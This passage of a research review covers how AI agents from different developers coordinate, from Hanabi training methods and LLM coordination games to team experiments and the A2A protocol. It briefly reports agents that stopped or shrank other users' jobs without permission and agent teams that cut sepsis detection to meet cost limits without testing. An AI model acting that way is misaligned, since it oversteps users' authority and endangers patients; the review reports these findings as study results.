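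Other-play alone would not help two aircraft in level flight at the same height. Swapping "climb" and "descend" leaves their problem unchanged, so when the labels are swapped at random, every choice works half the time.

Most tests of other-play compare runs of a single program. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied the program's details to imitate separate developers. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version of the program and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the variations made no meaningful difference. This is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions and discarded 11 of the original 22 because they played badly even with themselves. The test also did not cover developers who disagree about which relabellings to include.

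### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning removes hidden signals without needing a list of relabellings. An agent trained this way interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. At each turn, the method works like this:

1. The agent estimates the hidden facts on the assumption that all earlier moves were random. A random player is as likely to hint green whether or not the green card is playable, so the hint reveals only that the card is green.
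2. The agent chooses the move with the best expected result, assuming that both players will play sensibly from now on. It also assumes that they will keep reading each other's moves literally.

In the cat and dog game, this makes the light meaningless to Bob, so he would bail out if Alice signalled with it. Alice can work this out, so she removes the wall instead. Hu and colleagues found that separately trained agents all did this and scored 5 when paired with one another.

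The assumption about future moves is essential. In cognitive hierarchies, an older approach, a first-level agent assumes that its partner's future moves will be random too. Alice then expects Bob to ignore the animal, so she has no reason to pay for him to see it and bails out.

Developers can repeat the process, so that a level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. This brings some conventions back, but in an order that every developer can reproduce. Hu and colleagues tested the resulting agents in Hanabi with several kinds of partner, including one that had learned to favour colour hints and another that imitated people's games.

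| Method | Own copy | Separately trained, same method | Agent that favours colour hints | Imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play method from 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level 1 score shows that agents can play quite well without any conventions, though they score about 3 points lower. Agents at higher levels recover those points and also do better with both unfamiliar partners. But with another partner, an agent that favoured number hints, the score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4.

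Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has a single solution for a given starting assumption if the players take turns. Developers therefore have to agree on that assumption, the number of levels, how random to make the choices and, if the players move simultaneously, an artificial order of play. Training is imprecise in practice, and in the cat and dog game separate runs diverged at higher levels because some situations were too rare to learn from reliably. The method also doesn't let agents adapt to a partner during a game.

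### A simpler way to close the Hanabi gap

The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi by changing one setting in a standard learning method. They raised the entropy bonus, which rewards an agent during training for keeping its choices varied. With a low bonus, agents scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a bonus five times as large, they scored 24.48 and 24.45.

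The change mattered even more in larger groups. With five players, agents trained with a low bonus scored 24.09 in self-play and 0.32 in cross-play. With a higher bonus and a suitable neural network, they scored 23.73 in self-play and 23.59 in cross-play.

Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy, but that policy may be a poor one. Suppose that in the cat and dog game Alice loses 8 points for removing the wall and earns 1 for bailing out. She should remove the wall, for a net gain of 2. But a large bonus makes Bob guess so erratically during training that removing the wall is not worthwhile, and Alice learns to bail out. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could barely play.

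### Adding a signal from the current episode

Agents that have given up arbitrary conventions sometimes still face symmetrical options, with no fallback. Benintendi and colleagues built a game to isolate this problem. Two agents have seven steps to consider five cards, after which each privately picks one. They score 1 if they pick the same card, so guessing earns 0.2 on average. Self-play agents scored perfectly with their own copies but only matched chance in cross-play. Other-play agents scored at chance in both settings, and no entropy bonus raised cross-play scores above chance.

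The researchers' method, MATE, combines other-play with an imitation of joint attention, the human habit of following another person's gaze. Each agent receives a map of where its partner's neural network was focusing one step earlier. Training rewards the agent for focusing on objects that its partner is about to focus on. In the card game, the two agents' attention gradually settled on one card. MATE scored 0.872 in self-play and 0.823 in cross-play.

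The comparison with other-play is a little unfair, because other-play agents received no information about their partner and had to guess. A better comparison is a version of MATE that shared the maps but did not train agents to focus on the cards. It also performed at chance, so sharing the maps was not enough by itself. Without other-play, the agents again formed private conventions and failed in cross-play.

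| Cross-play score | Standard self-play | High entropy bonus | Other-play | MATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Chance | Chance | Chance | 0.823 |
| Cooking | 104.2 | 125.3 | 116.8 | 132.2 |

MATE's lead in the cooking game is uncertain, because the standard error of the high-entropy score is 14.4. The agents could see a shared part of the kitchen for only about two thirds of the game, which limited how much the maps could help. In a foraging game where two agents must collect each apple together, MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play, about twice the score of standard self-play.

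Attention maps are effectively messages, so developers would have to agree to share them in a common format. They would also need a way to match locations in one agent's view to locations in the other's. These requirements amount to a small protocol, though attention maps are less arbitrary than code words. In these experiments, all the agents had the same network design, which made the maps easy to exchange.

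### Detecting and joining a partner's convention

The methods so far are meant to produce agents that need few private conventions. Research on ad hoc teamwork is instead about how an agent can join partners who already have their own conventions. Researchers usually train many partners with different conventions, then train one agent to do well with all of them. That agent learns to recognise a partner's convention and follow it.

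Sriraman and colleagues point out that such an agent may follow a poor convention when its partner could have used a better one. Their method, ConventionPlay, trains agents in three stages:

1. Self-play produces agents that each know one convention.
2. Each of a new group of agents trains with partners from some of the conventions, but never all of them. These agents can adapt, within limits.
3. The final agent trains with both groups. It has to find out what its partner can do and guide it to the best convention they can share.

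The researchers tested ConventionPlay on three tasks: choosing matching actions 20 times in a row, meeting at one of six landmarks, and dividing the work of building an object. The table compares its normalised scores with those of the best competing method on each task, using the versions in which every convention had a different value.

| Task | Type of partner | ConventionPlay | Best alternative |
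|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Fixed | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Matching actions | Adaptive | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Adaptive | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Building an object | Fixed | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| Building an object | Adaptive | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The large gain in the building task came from breaking a deadlock in which two agents that had learned only to follow waited for each other to commit, much like the two Waymo cars at the narrow passage.

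Testing a partner takes time. In the matching task, ConventionPlay agents typically tried other actions for 3 to 6 steps before they followed a partner with a fixed convention, while agents trained with most other methods followed within 1 to 3. Sriraman and colleagues report a performance loss of 0–5% with fixed partners when conventions differ in value. In the building task, however, the loss was about 9% when only some of the conventions differed. The tasks also had few conventions, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a partner whose convention was missing from the training set.

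### Finding the conventions inside a policy

Knowing what a convention is helps in joining or removing it. Fukushima and Puphal measure conventions in Hanabi by the "convention gap", the difference between how often plays would be expected to fail if hints had only their literal meaning and how often they do fail. For example, when level 5 off-belief agents played a card immediately after a colour hint, the literal probability of failure averaged 41.1%, but only 0.8% of the plays failed, a gap of 40.3 percentage points. This situation accounted for three quarters of the agents' total gap.

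Over all plays, the gap was 1.6 points for level 1 agents, 21.7 for level 5 agents and 26.2 for people in 425 human games. The level 5 agents averaged 24.16 points per game and the people 18.52, so a larger gap does not mean better play. A gap also does not prove that there is a convention, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards would produce one too.

People and agents played similarly in common situations. The main difference was a move in which a player hints about one card to tell their partner to play another. When people played a card that had never been hinted immediately after a colour hint about a different card, the literal meaning of the hints implied a 69.6% chance of failure, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. The agents, which learned through off-belief training, rarely made this move at any level. The people came from an online community that publishes and teaches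 its conventions, which are close to a written protocol. An agent that joined them would need to know this move.

Fukushima and Puphal also blocked conventions to measure how much they contributed to the score. Preventing level 5 agents from responding immediately to colour hints lowered the score by 2.03 points, because they often played the same cards a turn later. Forbidding them to play cards about which they had only a colour hint lowered it by 5.77. Blocking eight kinds of play one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. A developer who removes one troublesome convention may therefore find that the agents have others with much the same effect.

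### When to avoid conventions and when to join them

In the lever game, the success of each approach depends on how the partner plays. Two other-play agents always pull the 0.9 lever, so they earn 18 points over 20 rounds. An other-play agent paired with a self-play agent, which always pulls one of the other levers, earns nothing. An adaptive agent could guess in the first round and then copy its partner's lever, for an average of about 19.1 points. But if both agents copy each other's last choice after an initial mismatch, they will swap levers every round and never match.

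The best evidence for avoiding arbitrary conventions is the near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi among agents trained in the same way. The games with people and the off-belief learning results show that the benefit can extend to other partners, but it is smaller and less reliable. The best evidence for joining conventions is ConventionPlay's results with adaptive partners, though these come from simpler tasks. Sriraman and colleagues did not test other-play or off-belief learning, so their study does not compare the two approaches directly.

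Avoiding conventions seems more suitable when agents meet once, have to act immediately and come from developers who can agree on a training method. Joining conventions is more promising when agents interact repeatedly and early mistakes do little harm. Two aircraft seconds from a collision cannot safely test each other with trial manoeuvres. Asmar's simulations showed that they cannot rely on predicting each other from a shared policy either.

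### What fully cooperative games leave out

In all these experiments, the agents receive the same reward and know the rules, which don't change during a game. Real developers may give their agents different goals, or describe the same task differently. They may also update an agent after other agents have adapted to it. The experiments measure average scores over many games, which can hide a rare failure that would be unacceptable in an aircraft or a car.

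Honesty is also easier in these games. The rules of Hanabi do not allow a false hint, and a MATE agent has no reason to disguise where it is focusing. If interests conflict, the same abilities can put an agent at a disadvantage. For example, a buyer's agent that readily adapts to its partner's convention could let a seller's agent choose a convention that favours the seller.

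## Experiments with language model agents from different developers

A language model can play a game it wasn't trained to play by reading the rules and reasoning about them. Models from different companies have also learned from much of the same human writing, so they might share enough conventions to coordinate at a first meeting, without the special training that Hanabi agents needed. Hayler and colleagues tested this with nine small games, each isolating one kind of coordination problem.

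The experiments used two kinds of agent. A text agent receives the rules, its role and the history of the game, and replies with one move at a time. A code agent receives only the rules and writes a program for both roles in advance. Both were told that the aim was to score well with independently produced partners.

Five models wrote programs: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows the average of their scores. "Own copy" means that one program plays both roles. "Same model" means that one model wrote the two programs on separate occasions.

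| Game | What the pair has to do | Own copy | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal which animal is there, or pay to reveal it | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ad hoc conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game, learning the answer after each | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Ad hoc conventions, permuted | Do the same when neither player knows which button produces which signal | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
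| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card through a choice of move, with one best code | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, fixed | Do the same with two equally good codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Brittle bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both players stay on it too long | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 |
| Narrow tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel that has room for only one in the middle | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
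| Matrix game | Pick a row and a column that meet at a high reward | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Permuted levers | Pick the same lever in each of ten rounds, with different numbering for each player | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

In Cat and Dog, removing the wall guarantees 5 points, but programs from different models averaged −0.51, about what blind guessing would earn. In the ten-round version, revealing the answer every round guarantees 50 points, but the programs averaged 25.5.

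Programs by the same model did not always match either. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged −7.5 with each other in Cat and Dog, although there were only three pairings. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored a perfect 10 with each other because the model kept choosing the same convention, but they averaged −1.63 with other models' programs.

The narrow tunnel recreates the problem of the two hesitating Waymo cars. Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned that the player heading right should give way, while GPT-5.2 reasoned that the same player should go first. Either rule works if both players follow it. If Claude's player heads left and GPT's heads right, both try to enter the narrow part and neither can move. If they swap directions, both wait.

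A program can also fail with a copy of itself and do better with a different program, as one of Claude's did in the lever game. It started with lever 1. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's lever if that lever had a higher number, and otherwise stayed put. Every other lever has a number above 1, so two mismatched copies both switch and so swap levers. Each copy's partner is then on a lower-numbered lever, so both stay put for the rest of the game. The copies match only if they start on the same lever, which happens one time in five, so they should average 2 matches in ten rounds. Claude's programs averaged 2.27 with their own copies and 6.20 with other models' programs.

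### Two "natural" conventions

Text agents can consider each situation as it arises, and Hayler and colleagues judged their reasoning more robust than the code agents'. But text agents from different models also scored well below 5 in Cat and Dog.

In the episode where Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob, Gemini first recognised that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", that a guaranteed 5 was "very safe" and that it had no way to be sure of a signal. It then went for 10 points anyway, reasoning that an action usually corresponds to the first option, so a light that is on should mean cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light was an active warning and that "the natural convention" was for it to mean dog. It guessed dog, and the pair lost 10 points.

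Gemini had just concluded that it could not be sure, so it had no grounds for the 75% confidence that makes signalling worthwhile. GPT-5.2 did not consider bailing out for half a point. Both models assumed that their partner would share a convention they found natural.

Some models had no usable convention. When the researchers gave each model the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the light on as Alice, whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the cautious strategy in both roles, removing the wall as Alice and bailing out as Bob if they saw only a light.

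### How wording changes the choice

The models' choices in Cat and Dog depended on the signals' names, even though the rewards do not. When the signals were a red light and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often and the two small cautious models removed it less often. Translating the whole description into German made Qwen3-14B bail out more often as Alice. Translation could also disrupt the many programs that relied on alphabetical order, since the names of the two animals sort in the opposite order in German.

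Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy, even though signalling should be safer with a copy, which ought to find the same convention natural. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on for either animal. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think went from removing the wall over 95% of the time to around 50%. The models had no consistent idea of the natural convention, but acted as though they did.

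The wording of a game can also help agents coordinate. In Tiny Hanabi, each player receives card 1 or card 2, and the first player can use moves A and C to signal which card they hold. Playing B guarantees 8 points if the partner responds sensibly. In the fixed version, either way of matching A and C to the cards can earn 10, and the programs nearly always settled on A for card 1 and C for card 2. They averaged 9.53 across models, whereas a reinforcement learning agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions would have taken the guaranteed 8.

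In the original version, only the reverse code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, can always earn 10. Some models followed the rewards and others followed the alphabet, and the average across models fell to 6.48. The familiar ordering, which helped when it agreed with the rewards, was harmful here. Another game offered a lever with a slightly higher reward and one with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward.

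Text agents did best when a signal had a fairly obvious meaning. In Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from their own hand to point to a target card in their partner's hand. If the partner has an identical card, that card is the natural answer. If not, the players can look for a card that shares a number or letter, or use elimination. Four models, tested in every combination, nearly always gave the hint a person would give. But in one game, Grok 4.1 Fast showed a card identical to the target, and GPT-5.4 chose a different card because it had worked out an elaborate code in which the obvious answer was wrong.

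### Stronger models are not reliably better

Qwen3-Max-Thinking has about 1 trillion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as Qwen3-14B, but it played Cat and Dog worse. More reasoning did not always help either. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because longer reasoning made it more likely to assume a shared convention that did not exist.

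Hayler and colleagues also tested three newer models as Alice. The table shows how often each removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning made the models more cautious here, and the effect was largest in Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Gemini changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3 Pro had consistently used the light, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 as Alice in all 20 of its games, which is the score Alice gets for removing the wall.

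Because results varied so much between versions, an agent that works well with another company's model this year may clash with next year's, even if the new model is better at everything else. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, and the mixed results give little basis for predicting how those models would do.

### Coordination-friendly definitions

Other-play and off-belief learning work when developers agree on a training method. For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose that developers instead agree on a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, which each developer adds to its agent's instructions. The hand-written version tells the agent to reject any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. It also tells the agent to check whether an equivalent signalling convention could replace the one in use and whether two similar players could exchange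 roles.

In Cat and Dog, this raised the scores of programs from different models from −0.51 to 4.46 and cut the share of games that ended in a coordination failure from 51% to 1%. The researchers also paired newer text agents (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2). Pairs of different models averaged about 2.9 points without the definition and scored exactly 5 in every game with it. Giving the agents worked examples of good coordination in other games raised the average to about 4.8, but some pairs still failed. Each pairing played only five games, so the benefit of the examples is uncertain. The evidence for the definition is much stronger because its record was perfect across all 80 games.

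Its effects in other games were less consistent. The table shows text agents paired with copies of themselves.

| Game and model | Score without definition | Score with definition | Failures without | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc conventions, Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 | 4% | 0% |
| Ad hoc conventions, GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 16% | 0% |
| Tiny Hanabi, Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.4 | 8.2 | 23% | 5% |
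| Tiny Hanabi, GPT-5.2 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 10% | 18% |
| Brittle bridge, Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 | −15.9 | 14% | 30% |
| Brittle bridge, GPT-5.2 | −13.0 | −13.7 | 10% | 10% |

In the ad hoc conventions game, the definition made agents too cautious. They could have agreed on a code in the first round or two and used it for the rest of the game, but they gave up points to reveal the answer every time and scored exactly 50. The failure rate fell only because the researchers count 50 as a success. That may be the right way to count when one mistake would be disastrous, but in ordinary repeated work, agents this cautious would lose much of the benefit of cooperation.

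The definition has a deeper limitation in the brittle bridge game. One player must cross while the other holds back, and the rules don't specify who goes first. The players therefore need arbitrary roles, which the definition instructed them to avoid. Originally, Grok's agents let the bridge collapse in some games, losing 1,000 points each time. With the definition, they avoided collapses but often waited for each other indefinitely, which was harmless but unproductive. Their average score of −15.9 over 50 games rules out even one collapse, since a single one would have lowered the average by 20.

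The definition also helped programs less than text agents. In the fixed version of Tiny Hanabi, it lowered the average score across models from 9.53 to 7.10, below the 8 points that the safe option guarantees. Apparently it made some programs less likely to use the shared alphabetical code but did not make all programs take the safe option.

To find a better definition, the researchers automated the search:

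1. GPT-5.4 proposed several short definitions, then edited the promising ones by adding, removing or rewording points.
2. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs without seeing any definition, and a separate critic revised them to comply with each candidate.
3. The system paired the revised programs in Cat and Dog and the brittle bridge, and kept the definitions that no other candidate beat overall.

The definition produced by the search is about two thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It instructs agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It worked better than the hand-written definition when Grok 4.1 Fast acted as a text agent, although the search had used only programs. It also modestly improved results when programs from different models interacted. But it did not improve results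 between separate programs by the same model for models other than Grok, and neither definition helped text agents in a small version of Hanabi.

### When the agents can talk

Most of these games allow only a signal or two. If agents can talk freely, they can explain their conventions, but they still have to notice that an explanation is needed. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on mazes in which each of two agents could see only about half the squares. The agents had up to 50 turns to find a route together and had to agree on every move. They could describe the maze in any format.

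Almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. Combining two half-maps could have been part of the difficulty, so the researchers also gave both halves to a single agent. About a third of the models did worse this way than with the complete map, but working with a partner reduced performance much more.

In one conversation, two copies of Grok-3 gave positions as pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. The agents did not immediately notice the mismatch because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. A collision avoidance standard would specify the order in advance. Here, either agent could have prevented the confusion by stating which order it was using.

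The opening message therefore mattered a great deal. OpenAI's o3 usually began by defining the coordinates, stating the starting position and asking for the missing squares. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained the symbols but not the coordinates. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, the pair averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

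Davidson and colleagues developed a method they call relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker one takes over. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models. Bringing in o3 partway through helped less the longer the weaker models had been talking, which suggests that it is easier to establish a convention at the start than to repair one.

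Two copies of the same model also disagreed less than two different models did, with 40% lower odds of a disagreement after allowing for factors such as the models' strength. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other, so testing each model only with itself would have overestimated how well they did together.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may establish their terms more carefully. Davidson and colleagues also argue more broadly that developers cannot write a fixed protocol for every situation in advance, or force every other developer to use one. Aviation avoids both problems because collision avoidance is one narrow task and regulators can keep non-compliant aircraft out, but most uses of language model agents have neither a narrow task nor such regulators.

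### Conventions within a population

Agents that meet repeatedly can develop conventions without discussing them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created groups of 24 agents running on the same model. In every interaction, two randomly drawn agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained points if they matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

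With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter by about the 15th round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. A shared convention can therefore emerge quickly when agents meet often and mistakes do little harm.

The letters were equally good, but the agents settled on some more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Sometimes this happened even when individual agents showed no preference in their first choice. With only two letters, agents nearly always kept a letter that had just succeeded and dropped one that had just failed. After a few interactions, however, they responded differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. In one comparison, an agent chose M 85% of the time after one history, but chose Q 45% of the time after the swapped version. Such differences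 built up as the agents interacted.

A group of agents could therefore be biased even if a developer tests a single agent and finds no bias. Ashery and colleagues did not mix models within a group, so their experiment does not show what would happen when populations with different conventions meet. They did add agents that always used a different letter, and when there were enough of them, the other agents switched to that letter. The number required depended on the model and was larger when the model favoured the existing convention.

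Some tasks require agents to make different choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. In one test, every agent saw the same record of past results. Also giving each agent in a group a different number raised the average from 6.00 jobs to 7.25 for the model Sol, and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. Giving all nine the same number lowered Sol's average to 5.12. Haiku made the same choice in every condition.

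Both conditions used the same numbers and differed only in how they were distributed, so the benefit came from the differences between agents rather than from having a number in the prompt. Giving agents different numbers is a much looser version of what a transponder address does for two aircraft. It needed no rule about what each number meant, but it did not guarantee a good result. Only 9 of 24 Sol groups and 13 of 24 Gemini groups completed all eight jobs.

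### One agent for each user

Agents often have to share a resource on behalf of people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single coordinator that serves all users with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The comparison used five models and 77 scenarios. The results below are for teams whose agents could message one another.

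| Task | Measure | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Opus 5: coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

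In a fourth task, the agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

Besides not having to coordinate, the coordinator has the advantage of receiving everyone's requests directly. The clinic task gives some idea of how much this matters. When each patient's information arrived in a single call, the gap was only about 4 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When it arrived in several calls, the gap grew to 15 points for Sonnet 5 and 36 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Opus 5 the gap was similar either way, and in most of its failures at least one agent had all the relevant facts but did not act on them.

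Agents often failed to meet requests even though they could message each other. In the meals and trips task, the request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but the agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases, because messages waited in a queue while it was working. The order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had read it and 19% to 36% of the time when it had not.

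The researchers then reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. For Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% of unchanged reruns. Allowing only one lead agent to place the order made almost no difference. The TCAS II computer similarly checks for a complement message before choosing a direction.

Other failures came from a lack of shared priorities. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 4 to 7 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher, so a good total score can hide behaviour that individual users would object to.

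Clear rules closed much of the gap. When the agents merging code knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead dropped the last item, both Claude models reached 97%. In the clinic task, telling agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Each set of rules was specific to its task, and someone with authority over all the agents had to introduce it.

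### Naming a safety lead

Even agents with the same goal can leave an important job undone because each treats it as somebody else's. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, since even perfect selection would have cost about $1,445 per patient at that detection rate.

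Teams tended to sacrifice safety to reduce cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A model's behaviour alone or in one team was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another team.

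In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task, so this explanation may not apply to every task.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everybody. Having a lead made it more likely that somebody would check the whole system, and the written requirements seemed to work by making individual decisions more cautious.

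Every agent in each team ran on the same Claude model, so the failures did not come from incompatible designs. Adding agents from other developers could introduce mismatched conventions. It would also make the remedy harder to apply, because a company can appoint a lead for its own agents but would need other companies' consent for that lead to change their agents' work.

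## Observations of AI agents from different makers in use

Outside the laboratory, agents from different companies mostly meet when one hands work to another. The main standard for this is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Google announced it in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects.

According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so an agent that asks for work cannot see the other's model, memory, tools or plans. It sees only a description of what the other agent offers and, once the job is under way, its progress. As with complement messages between aircraft, neither side needs to know how the other makes its decisions.

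### How one agent hands work to another

In A2A, the agent that asks for work is the client, and the agent that does it is the remote agent. For example, a planning agent that asks another company's agent for a driving route is the client.

1. **Card.** The remote agent's owner publishes a file called an agent card at a fixed address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills with example requests, the addresses where it accepts work, the protocol versions it understands and the ways to log in. The client reads the card.
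2. **Message.** The client logs in and asks for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. A message can contain text, files or structured data.
3. **Task.** The remote agent can answer a simple request at once. For anything longer, it creates a task with its own identifier and reports each change in the task's state.
4. **Result.** The remote agent sends back what it produced, such as a document, an image or a set of data.

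| State of the task | What the client can do |
|---|---|
| Submitted or working | Wait, or ask the remote agent to cancel |
| Waiting for information or for authorisation | Supply it, after which work continues |
| Completed, failed, cancelled or rejected | Start a new task, because this one accepts no more messages |

Some rules in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leave no room for interpretation. For example, every client following a task must receive the same events in the same order, and a message to a finished task must produce a specific error.

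Other rules leave more to the developer. A remote agent is allowed, but not required, to check whether it has already received a message. If the client gets no reply and sends the request again, one remote agent will recognise the duplicate and another may do the job twice. Repeating "book a table for four" could therefore produce two bookings, whereas collision avoidance systems can safely repeat "do not pass above" every second because receiving it again changes nothing.

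The specification is also inconsistent about when a remote agent should reply to a request. Its description of the sending operation requires an immediate reply, but its description of the settings requires the agent, by default, to wait until the task finishes or pauses. Ghumare follows the second reading and warns that this default is a likely cause of timeouts.

### Whose change prevails

The A2A protocol defines how two agents find and address each other, but it does much less to define what happens when both change the same thing.

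Suppose one client asks a coding agent to rename a function in a shared program. Another client asks a different company's agent to add a feature, and that agent writes code that uses the old name. Both agents correctly report that their tasks are complete, but the program no longer runs.

None of A2A's eleven operations lets an agent reserve a file or gives one agent's change priority over another's. The rule about the order of events doesn't help, because it applies within a task and these are two separate tasks. Cancellation doesn't help either, because a client can only request it, the remote agent may already have finished, and cancelling a task does not necessarily undo the work.

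Developers could add a priority rule as an A2A extension, which lets agents agree on more than the basic protocol. An agent's card can mark an extension as required, and the agent then rejects clients that do not support it. This would be much like Europe's refusal to admit aircraft without version 7.1 of TCAS II, except that each agent's owner would decide separately which extension to require. A rule about messages between agents would not apply if two agents accepted work from different clients and never contacted each other.

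### What one company found

*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes how Eon, a company that manages cloud data, uses the A2A protocol. Eon's assistant answers questions about a customer's business by passing them to specialist agents. About twenty of these agents run inside one service and don't need A2A. Eon uses the protocol for two specialists that its teams update on separate schedules, and for agents that customers build themselves.

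The agent card was the most useful part. Once a customer's administrator enters an address and login details, the assistant can send questions to the new agent without any change to Eon's code. The assistant chooses between agents largely by the descriptions on their cards.

But the same question can mean different things to different agents. Different teams at one company may define "active customer" differently, so the remote agent needs to be told who is asking. A2A has no standard place for this information. Eon puts it inside the identifier that groups messages into a conversation, and its own remote agents can extract it. Schifter points out that this works because Eon controls both ends. An outside agent probably couldn't interpret the identifier, because the convention is Eon's own and not part of A2A.

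Eon also wanted answers to come with evidence, such as the database query behind a number and the age of the data. It wrote an extension for this, in which a receiving agent that cannot read the evidence discards it and still shows the answer. Schifter says that separately deployed agents disagreeing about a data format "happens all the time".

Three other problems appeared only in use:

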